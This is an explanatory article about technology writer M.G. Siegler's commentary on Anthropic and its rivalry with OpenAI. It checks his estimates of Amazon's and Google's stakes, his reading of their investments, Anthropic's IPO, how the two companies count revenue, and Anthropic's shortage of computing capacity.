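# M.G. Siegler on Anthropic, Claude and the rivalry with OpenAI

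## Who is M.G. Siegler, and what does he write about Anthropic?

M.G. Siegler is an American technology writer and investor. He is the sole writer of Spyglass, a site of columns, short commentaries and newsletters. Much of the site covers Apple, streaming television and the film business, but since at least November 2024 he has also followed Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the AI system Claude, and its rivalry with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He writes about both mainly as businesses, covering who pays for them, who owns them, which is growing faster, and how far to trust their leaders' public statements.

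Siegler often uses the label "Big Tech" for the large established technology companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and "Big AI" for the leading independent AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) complained that people talk endlessly about both groups but hardly ever about how much of Big AI the large companies own.

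### From reporter to investor and back

Siegler grew up in Ohio and worked as a web developer before becoming a reporter at the technology news site VentureBeat in 2007. Two years later he moved to TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups, where he built a following with his coverage of Apple. In October 2011, aged 29, he agreed to join CrunchFund, a new venture capital firm run by Michael Arrington, his former boss at TechCrunch, as Primack reported in *Q&A with MG Siegler* (2011). The firm was small, raising $20 million in 2011, and VentureBeat called Siegler a "surprising partner recruit" because he came from journalism.

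In 2013 he joined Google's venture capital arm, Google Ventures, now called GV, and he stayed until 2024. GV's profile from those years, *M.G. Siegler*, describes him as a general partner investing in young consumer companies. His investments included Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, the payments company Stripe, and CTRL-Labs, which Meta later bought. He now writes about Meta often, but rarely favorably.

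Siegler launched Spyglass on January 22, 2024, after moving his family to London from the San Francisco Bay Area, where he had lived for 15 years. In the launch post, *In From the Cold*, he called himself "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes." He named three models: John Gruber's Daring Fireball, for short posts that link to other people's work; Ben Thompson's Stratechery, for long analysis by newsletter; and Matt Levine's finance newsletter, for how it draws on years of industry experience. Drawing on his own industry experience was the point of Spyglass. After a dozen years in venture capital, he wrote, he was tired of reading uninformed accounts of it and thought he could do better.

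He now writes commentary and rarely breaks news. A typical post links to a newspaper or wire service report and adds his view. For example, when Anthropic's prospectus leaked in September 2026, Siegler's *Anthropic's Apocalyptic S-1 • Meta Enterprise* (2026) relied on Reuters reporters Echo Wang and Aditya Soni, who had seen the document. So the facts in his posts are usually only as reliable as the report he links to, while the estimates and predictions are his own.

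### Columns, newsletters and the paywall

Spyglass started with a blog, a column and a newsletter, and everything was free for the first three months. On April 22, 2024, Siegler introduced a paid tier, which he described in Spyglass' *The Rings of Power* (2024). Members pay $10 a month or $100 a year for the columns, while the blog and a weekly newsletter stayed free. He named the tier "The Inner Ring" after a C.S. Lewis lecture about the pull of insider circles, and said he meant to demystify such circles in technology. He later added an audio version of the columns for members, and Spyglass' *About* page still listed the same price.

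The balance between the parts has shifted several times. After a year and 665 posts, Siegler announced in *One Year Undercover* that he would concentrate on longer pieces. Paying members would get one every weekday, and free email subscribers would get one or sometimes two a week. To make room, he suspended his daily newsletter, which he found had become a lot of work. He brought it back later in 2025 and kept renaming it until he settled on *Inklings* on April 22, 2026.

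*Inklings* is a set of links to the news with a paragraph or so of comment on each. Siegler said in *Inklings #001* that he wanted something simple to open, scan and close. He sent fifteen issues in the first six weeks and had reached number 34 by late November. In the archive at Spyglass' *Inklings*, OpenAI appears in the contents lines of eleven of those first fifteen issues and Anthropic in five. He also writes a smaller companion newsletter, Spyglass' *Afterthoughts*, which he describes as less formal and more conversational.

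From August 2026, the paid posts also include a new type, headed "Thoughts on", which usually pairs two stories from the day's news. Non-members may see very little of these posts. Siegler's *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back* (2026), from the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing, shows them only a paragraph calling Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic "truly massive", followed by a request to subscribe.

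Siegler appears monthly on the *Big Technology Podcast*, hosted by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, and writes up the conversation on his site. The write-ups can be the best free guide to his thinking. *Serious About Computing?*, from April 2026, discusses OpenAI's stock market plans and Anthropic's sudden growth and shortage of data centers at some length, and links to his earlier columns on each.

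Siegler's longer arguments about Anthropic are mostly in the paid part of Spyglass. The site's list of members' posts, *The Inner Ring*, runs from April 2024 to October 2026, and eleven of its entries name Anthropic in the title or summary. Eight of the eleven date from March 2026 or later, and only one, a March 2025 column on the size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, is older than November 2025. The newsletter is also only partly free. Siegler promised an item on Amazon's $25 billion investment in Anthropic in the first *Inklings*, but the free portion stopped before it.

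Siegler likes provocative headlines, so his titles and summaries can mislead readers about what his columns argue. The title and summary of his March 2026 column "Apple's Hail Mary, Anthropic's Savior" ("It sounds crazy, but hear me out…") might suggest that he expected Apple to buy Anthropic. In the free podcast write-up a month later, he called the piece "purposefully provocative" and said twice that the purchase was not going to happen, although he thought it might suit both companies. The title of *What if Anthropic is Right?*, by Siegler (2026), also sounds like an endorsement of the company's warnings about AI, but he wrote in the column, "I'm not saying I agree with that notion."

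In November 2025 Siegler published *Collect Them All (AI Edition)*, a list of Big Tech's investments in AI companies. He has kept it up to date, as he promised, so the page is not a record of what he knew when he first published it. The list includes Amazon as an investor in OpenAI, while the text underneath still has his original guess that Google or Amazon was "mere weeks away" from such a deal. His guess about Amazon was a good one.

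### His possible interests

Siegler spent about a decade at GV, and Google is one of Anthropic's largest backers. He says so when it is relevant. In *Collect Them All* he left GV's investments off the list, explained that he had worked there for many years, and recalled having to tell people that "we weren't meant to be strategic to Google". He meant that GV was supposed to invest for financial return, whether or not the companies served Google's plans.

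Siegler's past as a GV partner and his soft spot for Google could bias him for or against Anthropic, if they affect his view at all. Google owns part of Anthropic and gains when its value rises, but also competes with it through its own AI system, Gemini.

Less is known about his own investments. He still describes himself as an investor, but the *About* page doesn't list what he owns. There is no known statement from Siegler on whether he has a personal holding in Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft or NVIDIA. That proves little, since anyone with an ordinary US index fund owns a bit of the last four. Partners in venture firms also commonly keep a claim on the profits from deals made in their time, sometimes for years after they leave, and it is unclear whether Siegler has one at GV.

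In a footnote to the launch post, Siegler said he still could not talk about some things from his years as an investor. He lives partly off subscriptions and chose not to run advertising, so the companies he covers cannot threaten to pull their ads, though this business model does reward strong opinions.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and their models

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2021 a group of its researchers and managers left to found Anthropic after falling out with the leadership over how to develop AI safely. One of them, Dario Amodei, is Anthropic's chief executive, as Nusca notes in *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). Siegler's *Two AI Roads Diverged* (November 2025) traces the companies' rivalry back to this split. He writes that they parted over philosophy and have since grown apart in their products and how they do business. The public part of the column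 ends there.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's main business took the same legal form in October 2025, so that alone does not distinguish the two companies.

Both companies make large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on its GPT models. Anthropic uses the name "Claude" for both its models and its chatbot. The two products have rather different customers. About 80% of Anthropic's business comes from companies, according to *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, a report by the market researcher EMARKETER. The report expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in a given week of 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT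 and 21.8% for Gemini. Anthropic can therefore be close to OpenAI in revenue, or ahead of it, even though most people have never opened its app.

Many of those business customers build on Claude without using the chatbot. They connect their own software to Anthropic's models and set up agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang describe the engineering in Latent Space's *How Anthropic ships the #1 LLM in the World safely*, including how an agent's "brain" (the model) is kept separate from its "hands" (the part that acts).

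Siegler often refers to the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of its skill at cybersecurity. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts. The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, date from November 9, 2026, and also share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for access. For most programming and office work, Anthropic recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. Siegler's August 2026 post about Fable's "stalled growth" therefore concerned an earlier version of Fable.

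### How his picture of Anthropic changed

In two years Siegler's description of the company has gone through five stages.

- November 2024: he saw Anthropic as a challenger to OpenAI that depended heavily on its backers' money.
- November 2025: when Microsoft and NVIDIA invested in Anthropic, Siegler listed them beside Amazon and Google and called the whole web of deals "tangled and interwoven".
- April 2026: Siegler wrote that Anthropic might have overtaken OpenAI in annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, though he noted that the two companies measure it differently.
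- August 2026: Siegler now called Anthropic the "presumed leader in AI" and reported that opinion, online and in government, had turned against it.
- November 2026: with Anthropic on the stock market, Siegler, in *Inklings #034* (2026), counted it as a new trillion-dollar company and its initial public offering, or IPO, as the largest ever.

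## How does he read the money from Amazon and Google?

Anthropic has taken tens of billions of dollars from companies that also supply its chips and sell competing AI models. Siegler has written about these investments repeatedly since November 2024, mostly asking how much of Anthropic the investors own and what else they get for their money.

### Amazon's chips and the risk of lock-in

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest $4 billion in Anthropic, and in late 2024 it was discussing a second investment of similar size. Anthropic trained Claude on servers rented from Amazon and preferred those with NVIDIA chips. This time, as a condition of investing, Amazon wanted Anthropic to use large numbers of Amazon's own AI chips, called Trainium. In *Anthropic's Golden Fork in the Road*, Siegler thought accepting would make Anthropic "more of an Amazon affiliate".

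His worry was partly about software. Anthropic also had a deal with Google's cloud business, and it could move programs written for NVIDIA chips between Amazon's cloud and Google's fairly easily, because both rent out those chips. But it would presumably have to rewrite its software to use Trainium, which Google does not offer. Still, Anthropic needed the cash, and Siegler thought only a few companies could afford to train the next generation of models.

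He had also been wondering when Amazon might buy Anthropic, partly to rescue the delayed new version of its voice assistant, Alexa. He wrote that regulators would never have allowed that at the time, though the US government was about to change, and the new investment might work as an option to buy the company later. But he thought Anthropic must have noticed what a "nightmare" OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft had become.

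Anthropic took the money, which brought Amazon's total to $8 billion, and trained Claude on Trainium. There was no takeover, and the lock-in did not last. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. A month later Microsoft and NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Claude became the only leading model on all three big clouds, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*, although Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. By June 2026 Anthropic was also paying the rocket company SpaceX, which has its own competing models, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

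In *Anthropic's Big Tech Strategy Deepens*, Siegler called the Google deal "awkward for both Amazon and NVIDIA" and found it odd that Anthropic was growing more "wedded" to Big Tech just as OpenAI was trying to get away from Microsoft. Anthropic's later filings support his point about its growing ties to Big Tech. Having several suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on the group. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owed the three companies $269 billion under computing contracts by October 2026. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the big cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

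The second half of the comparison has held up less well. OpenAI did loosen its tie to Microsoft, but then took large investments from Amazon and NVIDIA. Siegler later estimated that large technology companies owned about as much of OpenAI as of Anthropic.

### Working out who owns what

Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, and Amazon did not publish the size of its stake, so Siegler had to estimate it from filings.

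Google's stake was easier to value. In March 2025 the *New York Times* obtained court documents from an antitrust case showing that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. In *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, Siegler multiplied that by the $61.5 billion valuation from Anthropic's latest funding round and got $8.61 billion. Google had invested a little over $3 billion, so it had nearly tripled its money on paper.

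For Amazon he worked in the other direction. In a quarterly report from May 2025, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $13.8 billion. Siegler assumed that Amazon had used the same $61.5 billion valuation, and divided:

$13.8 billion ÷ $61.5 billion = 22.4%

Amazon's $13.8 billion holding included some shares, but much of it was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later turn into shares. So 22.4% is an estimate of what Amazon would own after converting all the notes, and its stake before that was smaller. This estimate also relies on the $61.5 billion including the shares the notes would become. If it didn't, those shares must be added to the denominator, which lowers the percentage. In the extreme case where Amazon held only notes, it would be 13.8 ÷ 75.3, or 18.3%.

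By March 2026 Siegler had newer figures from Amazon's annual report, which listed $14.8 billion of Anthropic shares and $45.8 billion of notes, or $60.6 billion in total. He thought they still suggested a stake "in the 20% range", but on their own the figures give a smaller one. Anthropic's latest round had valued it at $380 billion including the $30 billion just raised (its post-money valuation), which gives Amazon 15.9%. Using the $350 billion valuation from before the new money gives 17.3%. To reach 20%, Anthropic would have to be worth only about $303 billion. As Siegler pointed out, the round was not finished when Amazon closed its books, so Amazon may have used a lower price.

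He then put together estimates for both companies:

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 6% |
| Google | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 2.6% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 1.3% | 23% |
| SoftBank | 0% | 13% |
| Total | about 37% | 46% |

Without SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, the OpenAI total is 33%. The OpenAI column includes money that had not arrived. Amazon had promised up to $50 billion but was paying only $15 billion at first, which bought about 1.8% of a company worth $850 billion. Microsoft's 23% was his guess at its stake after the new shares diluted its known 27%.

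Siegler also added each investor's percentage stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic together, which put Amazon first with 26% and Microsoft second with 24.3%. This is misleading because OpenAI was worth more than twice as much as Anthropic. By his estimates, Microsoft's holdings in the two companies were worth about $200 billion and Amazon's about $127 billion.

Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's final prospectus, the document it gave to investors before its IPO, put Amazon's stake after the IPO at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Siegler's 20% for Amazon looks too high by comparison, but Amazon had converted only some of its notes, and converting the rest would take it to 23.6%. It had good reason to want those shares eventually, because the notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*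 (2026), and the IPO price was $83. However, Amazon can convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12%, and it chose not to waive that limit for the IPO.

A fairer test is to repeat Siegler's method with the new numbers. At the IPO price, Amazon's shares were worth $161 billion, and the shares from its remaining notes would be worth another $128 billion. Dividing the total by Anthropic's reported $1.5 trillion valuation gives 19.3%. The prospectus percentage is higher because it leaves out other shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, presumably mostly to employees. The check is inexact because Amazon had invested more since March and Anthropic had issued many new shares, but Siegler's 20% looks like a good estimate. If the notes are counted, it was better than the "mid-to-high teens" that Fortune (2026) gave in June as the range of estimates from Amazon's filings.

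His 13% estimate for Google looks even closer, partly by luck. Google later bought about $30 billion more of Anthropic, while new shares issued to others reduced its percentage. Calculated the same way as Amazon's, Google's stake at the IPO comes to 9.8%.

Any estimate that starts from the value of the notes is uncertain, because even the lender, Amazon, and the borrower, Anthropic, disagree about it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the two companies' valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion in their 2026 filings.

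### Why did Anthropic sell shares so cheaply in April 2026?

In one week of April 2026 Amazon and Google both agreed to buy more of Anthropic. Amazon invested $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow, and Google invested $10 billion, with up to $30 billion to follow, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*. Anthropic promised to spend $100 billion to get up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, and was to get another 5 gigawatts from Google. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

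In *Inklings #003*, Siegler noted that Amazon and Google invested their first installments at the same price as the previous funding round, even though other investors had offered far more. He concluded that Anthropic was "freaking out over being compute-constrained", meaning desperately short of chips and data centers. If it had needed only cash, it could have sold to the highest bidder, but it sold to the two investors that could also supply computing capacity.

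Later events support this reading. At the end of May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than twice the April price per share, so Amazon and Google had received a very large discount. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* also describes how Anthropic rushed to find computing capacity after unexpected demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork. The shortage was real, though the discount may also have had other causes, such as loyalty to early backers.

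Siegler understated Google's maximum investment by about $10 billion. He wrote that Amazon and Google had each now invested about $13 billion and could each reach $33 billion, and that the numbers matched too neatly to be a coincidence. His Amazon figures are right. InterCapital also counts $8 billion of earlier investment, so the first installment of $5 billion brought Amazon to $13 billion, and another $20 billion would bring it to $33 billion. Google had previously invested about $3 billion, so its first installment of $10 billion also brought it to about $13 billion, but the remaining $30 billion would bring it to about $43 billion.

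Amazon had invested $18 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google had invested about $23 billion before the IPO and bought another $10 billion of shares in it, so its total did reach $33 billion, though not in the way he described.

### Are the investments a hedge?

Siegler explains all this buying as a hedge by the large technology companies. Google has Gemini, and Amazon has its Nova models. If those succeed, the companies profit directly. If customers prefer Claude, the companies profit from their shares in Anthropic, from renting chips to it, and from the fees they take when their cloud customers buy Claude. Siegler summed it up as "Heads they win, tails they win". He also thought the investments were meant to counter similar deals by competitors.

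In early 2026 Amazon, already Anthropic's largest shareholder, was considering investing up to $50 billion in OpenAI. In *Alexa+ Plus ChatGPT?*, Siegler suspected that Amazon's own models were not good enough and that it wanted to use OpenAI's alongside Claude in Alexa. Amazon's large stake in Anthropic had apparently not given it much special treatment. Siegler quoted a report that Amazon's staff could not customize Claude any more than other customers could, while OpenAI was discussing building special models for Amazon.

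Google's stake in Anthropic protects it if Claude beats Gemini, but not if demand for AI as a whole disappoints, a risk Siegler's coin toss leaves out. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic ran out of money, its shares would lose their value, and Google and Amazon might not collect on those contracts. Both companies also invest partly to win customers, since some of the money comes back as payments for chips and cloud services. Siegler acknowledged this but treated it as a bonus.

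A more common objection is that owning shares does not give control. According to the 2025 court documents, Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic and had no votes, board seats or right to send an observer to board meetings. Siegler agreed that none of the stakes was controlling, but thought this was "undoubtedly only because that would actually raise red flags".

The arrangement stayed in place after the IPO. All of Amazon's and Google's shares are in a non-voting class, which Anthropic created mainly for business partners. These shares become ordinary voting shares if the partners sell them to an outsider, so Amazon and Google cannot use those votes themselves. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board.

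Amazon and Google's influence comes mainly from being suppliers. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in, and that they can see some of its prices. It called these conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create the kind of deep conflicts regulators had worried about. The title of Siegler's column says that Big Tech increasingly "owns" Big AI, which is accurate about who gets the profits but could mislead readers about who makes the decisions.

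### Should Apple buy Anthropic?

Apple is the exception in Siegler's account, with no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. It chose Google's Gemini to improve its voice assistant, Siri. Siegler has twice suggested a much more drastic solution.

In *Five "Game Change" AI Deals for Apple*, Siegler (2025) put Anthropic first on a list of companies Apple might buy to catch up in AI. He thought the two had similar cultures and the purchase would put Apple "right back in the game immediately". But it would probably cost over $100 billion, and Apple's largest acquisition had been the headphone maker Beats, for $3 billion. He also thought the stakes held by Google and Amazon, which he then believed might own 25% of Anthropic, were an obstacle. He called the deal "very, very, very unlikely".

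A year later, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Siegler again made the case for buying it in *Apple's Hail Mary, Anthropic's Savior*. He admitted that the purchase would be more than twice the size of any previous takeover, but added that these were not normal times. The argument itself is available only to paying subscribers.

In *Apple Should Buy Anthropic (But Likely Won’t)*, the productivity writer David Sparks expects people to rely less on separate apps and more on an AI agent with access to all their data. Apple already controls the devices, operating system and privacy protections that such an agent would need, but it lacks a first-rate model. Sparks also thinks Anthropic's emphasis on safety suits Apple's image, and notes that Apple had just made a $42 billion profit in one quarter. He still calls buying Anthropic a "pipe dream", because Apple does not make deals like that.

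Apple buying Anthropic has since become even less realistic, because at the IPO Anthropic was worth about fifteen times what Siegler thought Apple might have to pay in 2025. The obstacle to a sale is also now the founders, who have a majority of the votes, rather than Google and Amazon, which have none.

### What the backers gained from the IPO

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Siegler expected Amazon and Google to be celebrating, and noted that NVIDIA also had a large stake. At the IPO price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares and Google's 1.77 billion were worth about $308 billion together. The two companies had invested about $51 billion, including Google's purchase at the IPO, so Lichtenberg put their combined gain at roughly $260 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, which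 raised the gain to over $300 billion. Neither figure includes Amazon's unconverted notes.

Almost all of these gains are still unrealized. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the IPO, for about $2 billion, but did not name them. Even if Amazon and Google had been the only sellers, they would have sold less than 1% of their shares. Some of the gains had already raised their reported profits, however. Lichtenberg noted that Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, between January and September 2026.

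Several of the backers, though not Amazon, bought more in a separate sale alongside the IPO. Seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at $83 each. Google and NVIDIA bought $10 billion each, and Microsoft, the chip designers AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the rest.

Siegler called these purchases "sidecar sales" and wrote that they brought the amount Anthropic had raised in a day to just under $120 billion. The total is right, but about $2 billion of it went to the selling shareholders, so Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees.

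## Why does he think Anthropic caught up with OpenAI?

Siegler attributes Anthropic's rise mainly to its choice of customers. Anthropic sold a few products to companies that would pay well for them, while OpenAI spent heavily to serve a huge number of people, most of whom paid little or nothing. He drew this contrast in November 2025 in *Two AI Roads Diverged*, under the line "Anthropic goes for profit as OpenAI goes for broke".

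### Profit and scale

Anthropic and OpenAI were each on course to burn about 70 cents for every dollar of sales in 2025. According to Built In's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic*, OpenAI would burn $9 billion on sales of $13 billion, and Anthropic nearly $3 billion on sales of $4.2 billion. But Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, while OpenAI projected $74 billion in operating losses by that year.

Anthropic's plan depended on what its customers cost to serve and what they paid. Every answer from an AI model uses computing capacity, so a free ChatGPT user costs OpenAI money and brings in none unless OpenAI shows them ads. Businesses pay for Claude per employee or by the amount of work the models do. An agent may spend an hour on one programming task, which uses far more capacity than a chat. The bill is also far larger, but an employer will pay it if the agent saves enough of a programmer's time.

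The weakness of this model is that revenue can depend heavily on a few customers. Siegler pointed out in September 2026 that two undisclosed customers had provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue the year before.

OpenAI hoped to earn more from its larger audience through advertising. Siegler (2026), in *Inklings #022*, thought this might be the most important thing the company was working on, because Anthropic had ruled out ads and so could not copy it. He was unsure it would work. He thought charging advertisers per click or per view made little sense in a chatbot, and that OpenAI would have to invent new formats. He also noted that OpenAI had moved most of its resources into the business market, where Anthropic was strongest, and asked, "Can they really do both here?"

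*OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by November most of OpenAI's revenue came from business customers, according to its president, Greg Brockman. The contrast between OpenAI as a consumer company and Anthropic as a business supplier therefore describes 2025 better than the end of 2026. But OpenAI had moved toward Anthropic's market, which fits Siegler's view that Anthropic had chosen the better one.

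### Did focus help?

Siegler's second explanation is that Anthropic did fewer things. OpenAI's management seems to have agreed. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told employees that they should not pursue "side quests" while Anthropic was winning over businesses and programmers, according to MacRumors. In the previous year OpenAI had launched a video app, Sora, and bought a hardware company from the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

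A month later, in the first *Inklings*, Siegler wrote that OpenAI had been doing "far too much" and acknowledged that focus had helped Anthropic. But he was writing about OpenAI's new image generator, which he thought was very good, and Claude had nothing like it. He called image generation a "fairly core competency", including for business customers, and expected Anthropic would have to match it at some point. He may be right in the long run, but Anthropic had roughly caught up with OpenAI in revenue without it.

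Anthropic focused on programming, where other companies were under severe pressure. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, offers its users models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies also compete with Cursor by selling their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and agreed to pay $10 billion if it did not. Siegler thought Cursor had accepted because it was under "immense pressure" from the AI companies, which had decided that coding was the most important market to own. He wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would now withdraw their models from Cursor. That would cost them revenue, but Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it could use the capacity Cursor's customers were taking up.

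The $60 billion price for Cursor also suggests that the pressure had limits, since a buyer would hardly pay that much if it expected Anthropic and OpenAI to take the whole market.

Google had fallen behind too. The first *Inklings* listed a subscriber-only item called "Google Behind in AI Coding", and by June Siegler was asking whether Google was behind in AI generally. Noam Shazeer, a researcher Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back less than two years earlier, had left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, was going to Anthropic. Google's new flagship Gemini model was late and was rumored to be not as good as Mythos or Fable. In October, Siegler (2026) noted with some amusement in *Inklings #029* that a new Google product, Gemini Agent, could run on Claude instead of Gemini.

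He still thought Google "should be fine" if customers began to care more about cost than about having the best model. Such a shift would be bad for Anthropic, which charges high prices for its strongest models. In June, Siegler wrote in *Inklings #018* that some users were already looking elsewhere as costs rose, and that he expected more systems that do part of the work on the user's own device.

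### OpenAI's "super app" and Claude's answer

OpenAI responded to Claude by combining its products in one program, which it called a "super app". Anthropic already had a Mac app with chat, Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work. In April 2026 Siegler thought OpenAI's plan was sound, because it used the company's main strength, the enormous number of people who already had ChatGPT. The danger was that the app would get too complicated.

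The plan also meant giving chat a smaller role. Siegler's *Chat is dead*, from June, takes its title from what a senior OpenAI employee told the *Financial Times*. The employee meant that the future lay with agents that carry out tasks, and OpenAI was giving Codex more prominence and resources.

OpenAI released the first version of its ChatGPT superapp in July. It combined ChatGPT, coding and web browsing, and added a "Work" mode much like Cowork, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*. Siegler wrote that "it super sucks". He thought OpenAI had made a straightforward chat app look and act like Anthropic's Mac app, which he called "sort of a mess", with too many switches and odd design choices.

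In September Anthropic simplified its app by merging Claude's chat with Cowork. Until then users had to choose the right box for each request. In *Inklings #026*, Siegler (2026) asked why they had needed to, since a clever AI system should be able to sort requests itself. He wants one box per service, but he did not mind that Claude Code stayed separate. OpenAI had meanwhile cut its app from five or six areas to two, one of them for coding.

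The two companies' products have grown more alike since Siegler wrote that the companies had diverged. Both now offer an app with general work in one place and programming in another. He was right that OpenAI was responding to Claude, but he thinks little of both designs, so it's hard to credit Anthropic's success to a better app. Its models and choice of market are more likely reasons.

### Has Anthropic really passed OpenAI in revenue?

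In April 2026, Siegler wrote that Anthropic "may" have passed OpenAI in annualized revenue. Although the companies calculate that figure differently, he thought there was "no denying the trend lines". A few months earlier, Amodei had told *Fortune* that Anthropic would probably pass OpenAI within a year. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast* that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by August.

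In October, Siegler explained how the two companies count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic counts the full $100, while OpenAI generally counts only the $80 it receives. There are accounting reasons for each choice, so Anthropic was not necessarily inflating its number. But OpenAI, or its investors, had now published a figure that used Anthropic's method. It came to nearly $70 billion, about $20 billion more than OpenAI's usual method gave, and the *Financial Times* asked where the "missing" $20 billion had gone. Siegler thought the fuss was mostly about appearances, and that companies would do better to state their actual revenue.

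The choice of method makes a large difference to Anthropic's lead. Its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up about 47% on the previous quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). If revenue grew at a steady rate over those months, September's revenue alone works out at about $77 billion a year:

| OpenAI's annualized revenue | Approximate figure | Anthropic's lead at $77 billion |
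|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usual method | $50 billion | 54% |
| Anthropic's method | $70 billion | 10% |

These are rough estimates, and Anthropic's would be a little lower if its growth was slowing during the quarter, but they suggest that Anthropic was ahead by the autumn on either method. April is less certain, so Siegler was right to say "may". Anthropic's method adds about 40% to OpenAI's figure, which could easily have wiped out a narrow lead.

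### The cost of too few data centers

In his April podcast write-up, Siegler also said that Anthropic had spent much less than OpenAI on infrastructure, which made its accounts look better, but he warned that this "may be about to bite them in the ass" and force it to hunt for data centers. He had recorded the conversation at the start of the week, and by Friday, April 10, a Spyglass (2026) newsletter included an item called "Anthropic's Compute Crunch".

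Anthropic then looked for more computing capacity. Besides its April agreements with Amazon and Google, it rented data centers from SpaceX, even though Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had called Anthropic "Misanthropic". Siegler thought both sides needed the deal. Anthropic got capacity quickly, and SpaceX got a new source of income just before its own IPO. He thought it also helped that both had fallen out with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

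This capacity was expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on costly short-term computing contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that quarter. If that capacity had cost about 11% less, Anthropic would have broken even.

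Siegler's warning was therefore correct, though the damage so far was small, with an operating loss of about 3% of revenue. Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on its convertible notes. The extra capacity also let Anthropic serve customers it might otherwise have turned away, and revenue from them offset some of the cost.

He was less fair about the cause, because Anthropic had not ignored data centers. In November 2025, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, a large bet for a company with annualized revenue below $9 billion. Epoch AI, a research group, later identified nearly $50 billion of debt tied to the project, including about $35 billion to buy systems built on Google's chips. Anthropic's revenue then grew roughly fivefold in half a year, which is less time than it usually takes to build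 a large data center. Amodei had said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", and his caution would have looked wise if demand had stalled.

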